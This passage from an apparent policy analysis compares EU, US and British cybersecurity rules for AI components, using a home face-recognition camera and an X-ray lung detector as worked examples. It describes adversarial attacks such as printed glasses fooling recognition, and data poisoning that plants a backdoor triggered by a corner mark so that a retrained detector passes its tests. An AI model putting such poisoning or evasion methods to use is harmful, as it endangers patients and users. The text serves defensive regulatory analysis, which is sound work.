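Article 15 of the AI Act contains no test methods, measurements or pass marks. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves providers with little idea of how to prove robustness. According to the paper, a provider has to define robustness by deciding which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand.

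For the face-recognition camera, the first choice can determine whether the results reveal a weakness. Suppose the company tests the camera on 9,000 visits by residents and 1,000 by strangers. It fails to recognise 99 residents and mistakes one stranger for a resident, so it is right 99% of the time. The company then repeats the test with the strangers wearing printed glasses, and the camera mistakes 50 of them for residents. Overall accuracy falls only to 98.5%, which looks robust, but the camera now mistakes strangers for residents 50 times as often. A standard that did not specify the measurement would let the company report only the overall accuracy.

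A single pass mark for every product would not work either, because a camera that opens a door must be much harder to fool than one that only greets visitors. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards for shared principles and terms, more specific standards for each field, and a regularly updated collection of tests. This approach would also suit Article 15(5), because attackers change their methods faster than committees revise standards. It would mean more work for standards bodies that are already behind schedule.

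AI agents make the problem harder. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear limits when it goes into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. An agent that chooses its own tools and steps can meet situations that nobody tested. The CRA suits agents somewhat better, because a manufacturer can limit what an agent's commands can do, as with the camera that accepts only a fixed list of commands.

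European standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18282, a standard for the cybersecurity of AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union was describing the AI Act's standards as delayed. Once the Official Journal cites such a standard, systems that meet it will be presumed to conform with the parts of Article 15 of the AI Act that it covers, but not with the CRA.

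The European Commission has planned guidance on how the two laws interact, but it is unclear whether the guidance has been published. It could settle some of these questions, including what the declaration of conformity must contain. In the meantime, the maker of a high-risk product can protect itself by addressing each attack listed in Article 15(5) by name in its CRA risk assessment.

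## How rules in the United States and Britain treat the same components

The EU named data poisoning and adversarial examples in a law, the AI Act. American and British authorities have named these attacks mainly in guidance and a voluntary code, while their binding rules for connected products deal with conventional software and passwords.

The closest American counterpart to the CRA covers only medical devices, so a hypothetical X-ray machine has to take the home camera's place. Its maker downloaded an open-weight image model, fine-tuned it on labelled X-rays from a supplier, and built the resulting detector into the machine, where it marks possible collapsed lungs. Hospitals connect the machine to their networks. (In the EU this machine would come under the rules on medical devices, not the CRA.)

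### What section 524B requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to "cyber devices", meaning medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold, interprets "connect" broadly enough to include a device with a USB port that engineers use only for servicing.

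A company that applies to sell a cyber device must:

- submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure;
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure;
- release patches on a regular, justified cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
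- give the FDA an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The FDA receives the plan and the SBOM before the device goes on sale, whereas under the CRA many manufacturers assess themselves and hand over documents only if an authority asks. But section 524B has no equivalent of the CRA's 24-hour deadline for reporting exploited vulnerabilities. Separate FDA rules require reports of certain injuries, malfunctions and corrections.

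The duties in section 524B arise when a company submits an application, so they do not automatically apply to a machine already on the market. If the maker later needs permission to modify the machine, section 524B applies to that application. The CRA's exemption for older products works similarly.

### Whether the American rules cover weights

Section 524B does not define software. The main guidance on the section, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), quotes a definition from NIST, the US standards agency, that includes "computer programs and data stored in hardware". The detector's weights are data that the machine stores in hardware, so they fit this wording better than the CRA's "computer code".

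The definition quoted by the FDA is weak support for calling weights software. It appears in a footnote explaining why programmable logic counts as software, and it goes on to refer to memory that is typically read-only. Many devices keep their weights in memory that an update can overwrite. The American wording could more easily cover weights than the European wording, but it does not settle whether they are software.

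The FDA recommends a fuller software bill of materials (SBOM) than the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which requires at least the top-level dependencies. The FDA's list should also include the software that each component depends on. The application to the FDA should state how well each component's maker supports it, when that support ends and which known vulnerabilities the component has. The FDA also recommends giving users continuous access to the SBOM, while the CRA lets manufacturers keep theirs private.

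A hospital could therefore find out that its X-ray machine contains a faulty runtime without waiting for the manufacturer to announce it. It might not learn that the detector was built from a poisoned base model, because SBOM standards designed for traditional software cannot properly describe datasets and trained models, as Rajbahadur and colleagues point out. The manufacturer would have to use a newer format that can describe them, which the FDA does not specifically ask for.

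### Poisoning, evasion and the origin of data

The FDA warns in its cybersecurity guidance that cryptographic checks "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". The toy detector showed the same limit when its poisoned weights passed every check.

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, covers attacks on models in more detail. Besides the threats in the table, it lists model theft, deliberate overfitting, and gradual changes to the input that make the model less accurate.

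| Threat | Example | Controls the FDA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone relabels X-rays so that the detector misses collapsed lungs | Authenticating and cleaning data, hashes, detection of anomalies, adversarial training |
| Model evasion | Someone alters an X-ray so that the detector misreads it | Adversarial training, strict checks on input |
| Data leakage | Someone obtains patients' images from the training data | Access controls, encryption, removal of identifying details |
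| Manipulated bias | Someone plants a backdoor that makes the detector fail for one group of patients | Data authentication, continuous monitoring of performance |

Adversarial training, which includes attacks in the training examples, can make a model less accurate on ordinary images, so the FDA asks companies to explain how they manage the trade-off. Some of the FDA's other suggestions are weaker. Hashes cannot detect labels that were already false when the data arrived. The FDA also suggests hiding a watermark in the model to counter forged data, but a watermark proves who owns a model and does little to keep forged data out.

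At a minimum, the FDA asks for malformed-input tests and penetration tests. These tests can find crashes and ways to break in, but they are poor at finding backdoors.

The draft's section on data may do more for security, although the FDA wrote it mainly to prevent bias and inflated test results. The maker of the X-ray machine would have to describe:

- which hospitals the images came from, and when;
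- who labelled them, with what expertise and instructions;
- how it checks the labels and deals with incorrect ones;
- how it stores the data and keeps track of versions;
- how it keeps the test images away from the developers.

The FDA recommends that annotators work without seeing each other's decisions, which would help expose a dishonest annotator. Test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images, so an attacker who controlled one supplier would not also control the test.

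If a company starts from a pre-trained model, the FDA asks which dataset the model's developer used and how the company obtained the model. The CRA probably does not require manufacturers to list either images they bought or the base model's training data. The FDA's request will be hard to meet for many open-weight models, because their developers rarely publish full details of the training data. A manufacturer might have to choose a better-documented model, even if it performed slightly worse.

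The draft has no legal force. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the FDA had made finishing the draft a top priority for fiscal year 2027. The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI and published a discussion paper on the subject in August (FDA, 2026). Companies can already use AAMI CR515:2025, a document on machine-learning medical devices, for threat modelling. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes it in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

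The FDA and the CRA also treat the theft of personal data differently. The FDA generally does not count a loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety, and leaves it largely to privacy laws. Under the CRA, a camera probably has a vulnerability if someone can extract faces from its model's weights, even if it detects people perfectly.

### Approving model updates in advance

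In the United States, a significant change to a medical device can require a new application to the FDA, which would be impractical for a detector that its maker retrains every few months. Section 515C of the same Act therefore lets the FDA approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, a plan should have three parts. For the X-ray machine they might look like this:

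1. **The planned changes.** The maker will retrain the detector every three months on new X-rays from the same five hospitals.
2. **The method for making and testing them.** Each new version must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs overall and at least 85% in every age group, on images the developers have never seen.
3. **An assessment of their effects.** Retraining could make the detector worse for some patients, so the maker tests each age group separately and keeps the previous version ready to restore.

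The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of the original application, and the maker then doesn't need a new application for each change the plan describes. If a new version finds 94% of collapsed lungs overall but only 78% in children, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Jha notes in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that plans apply only to changes that would otherwise need a new application.

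Planning changes in advance also helps manufacturers under the CRA, because a change that the original risk assessment covered is less likely to count as a substantial modification and make the product legally new.

| Change after sale | X-ray machine with an approved plan | Home camera under the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on images from the same checked sources | No new application if it passes the plan's tests | Probably not a substantial modification if the original assessment covered it |
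| Retraining that makes the detector much worse for one group | The plan does not allow its release | The company must reassess the risk if an attacker could take advantage |
| Retraining on images that anyone can upload | Outside this plan, so the ordinary rules apply | Probably substantial if the company never assessed the risk |
| Learning a new task, such as finding broken ribs or naming visitors | Outside this plan, so probably a new application | Probably substantial |

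The main difference is who decides, and when. The American company knows before it retrains that the FDA accepts its method, whereas the camera company decides for itself whether a change is substantial, and an authority may disagree years later. But the camera company has more freedom to respond to unexpected events. The two tests also have different purposes. The FDA considers whether a device is safe and effective, so a loss of accuracy matters even if no attacker could use it.

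A change control plan is vulnerable if someone poisons the new training data. Suppose an attacker relabels X-rays that have a small mark in one corner, and the detector learns to ignore collapsed lungs whenever the mark appears. The new version passes every accuracy test because no test image has the mark, and the maker releases it without an FDA review. A full application might not reveal the backdoor either, but reviewers can check who can edit the labels, so it makes sense to include controls on label editing in the plan's method.

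When a change does need an application, the FDA asks for less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Its examples include an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged. A retrained detector seems to qualify, but that is hard to reconcile with the draft on AI-enabled devices, which describes training data as one of the main routes of attack. The FDA qualifies its examples with "in general" and "could include", so it can still ask for more. A careful company would supply evidence about its data whenever the source changes.

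### Britain's rules for consumer devices

Britain regulates the home camera under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. The government set the detailed requirements in regulations made in 2023, which took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network, and generally exclude medical devices. Manufacturers have three main security duties:

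- **Passwords.** Each device must have its own password, or the user must set one. Manufacturers may not use easily guessed passwords, such as ones that count upwards from one device to the next.
- **Vulnerability contact.** The manufacturer must publish a way to report security issues, acknowledge reports and tell the reporter how the work is progressing.
- **Support period.** The manufacturer must publish the minimum period for which it will provide security updates, with an end date.

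These duties have little effect on the detector. A good password makes it harder for an intruder to log in and replace the weights, but the camera does not have to check the weights before it loads them. The company does not need an SBOM, and none of the three duties covers its training images.

The second and third duties can apply to a weakness in the model, but only in a limited way. If a researcher reports a printed coat that defeats the detector, and this counts as a security issue, the company must acknowledge the report and provide progress updates, but it does not have to retrain the detector. It must also state how long it will provide security updates, but it may choose a short period, whereas the CRA normally requires at least five years. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is still £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

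The government took the three duties from a much longer list of good practice, which the standards body ETSI had developed into EN 303 645, a standard for consumer devices. The standard also has provisions on verifying a device's software and keeping it up to date, but the British regulations leave those voluntary.

### The British AI security code and the ETSI standard

Britain's more relevant document for models is the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover everything from design to the disposal of old models and data. ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code in April 2025, and later a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard are voluntary, so their "shall" provisions bind only organisations that choose to follow them.

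The code treats anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer. That includes both the publisher of the camera's base model and the camera company, which fine-tuned it. Several provisions deal directly with problems that the CRA leaves to interpretation:

| Problem | What the code expects |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a model before a buyer downloads it | Developers publish hashes of the model components they release |
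| Nobody knows what a product's model came from | Organisations keep an inventory of their AI assets and how they depend on each other |
| A company wants to use a poorly documented model | It must be able to justify the choice |
| Public training data turns out to be poisoned | Developers record where the data came from and how they used it |
| A major update changes the model's behaviour | Developers test its security again, as they would for a new version |

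For public data, the code recommends that developers record each item's web address and when they downloaded it. This would help them trace poisoning by attackers who buy expired addresses. If an attacker bought an address in May, a company that downloaded an image from it in March can rule out that attack, while one that downloaded the image in June knows to investigate the models trained on it. The record does not prevent poisoning, and the code acknowledges that developers may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

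The rule on major updates is simpler than the FDA's plan or the CRA's test for substantial modification. The company only has to repeat its security tests, which is usually the most useful response to a retrained model. It does not have to decide whether its product is legally new or ask anyone's permission. But the company judges what counts as "major" and whether the tests were good enough, and no authority checks the result.

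EN 304 223 could help the camera company show a notified body that it has considered poisoning. But following the standard creates no presumption of conformity with the CRA unless it is cited in the Official Journal for that purpose.

### The regimes side by side

The table applies the three regimes for the home camera to that product, and the American rules to the X-ray machine.

| | EU: CRA | US: section 524B and FDA guidance | Britain: device regulations | Britain: AI code and EN 304 223 |
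|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Camera | X-ray machine | Camera | Camera |
| Integrity | Must protect programs and data from unauthorised changes | Law: reasonable assurance of security. Guidance: signed software, checks on data | Secure passwords only | Track and protect models and data; publish hashes of released models |
| Component lists | SBOM required, but probably not for bare weights | Law: SBOM. Guidance: support dates and known flaws. Draft: origin of the base model and data | None | Inventory of AI assets and record of data sources |
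| Vulnerability handling | Must fix flaws without delay and report exploited ones | Law: monitoring and disclosure plan, submitted before sale | Must acknowledge reports, but need not fix flaws | Disclosure policy and security tests |
| Updates | Security updates, normally for at least five years | Law: regular and urgent patches; retraining under an approved plan. Guidance: what the plan contains | Must state the support period, with no minimum | Updates where possible; new tests after major changes |
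| Binding? | Yes | Law yes, guidance no | Yes | No |

Several of the largest differences come from the text of the laws. The EU requires integrity protection for data, the United States requires a security plan before sale, and Britain's regulations require neither. Differences over poisoning, evasion and the origin of training data come mostly from guidance, because neither section 524B nor the CRA's articles mention them. The FDA has begun to explain what "reasonable assurance" means for a model, while the European Commission's guidance on the CRA has so far focused on conventional software.

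How much guidance matters depends on who enforces it. A company may depart from the FDA's recommendations if it can meet the law another way, but it still needs the FDA's permission to sell. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nurses' station lacks the encryption to stop a recently discovered threat. The FDA may ask the maker for more test data and would probably refuse to clear the product if the data is inadequate. A British camera maker, by contrast, can ignore the AI code and still sell its camera lawfully.

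The European Commission could follow the FDA's example without changing the CRA, because the duty to provide appropriate security is broad enough to cover poisoned training data. The British rules contain no such duty, so ministers would have to add a requirement to the regulations, as the 2022 Act allows, to make the camera company protect its detector.
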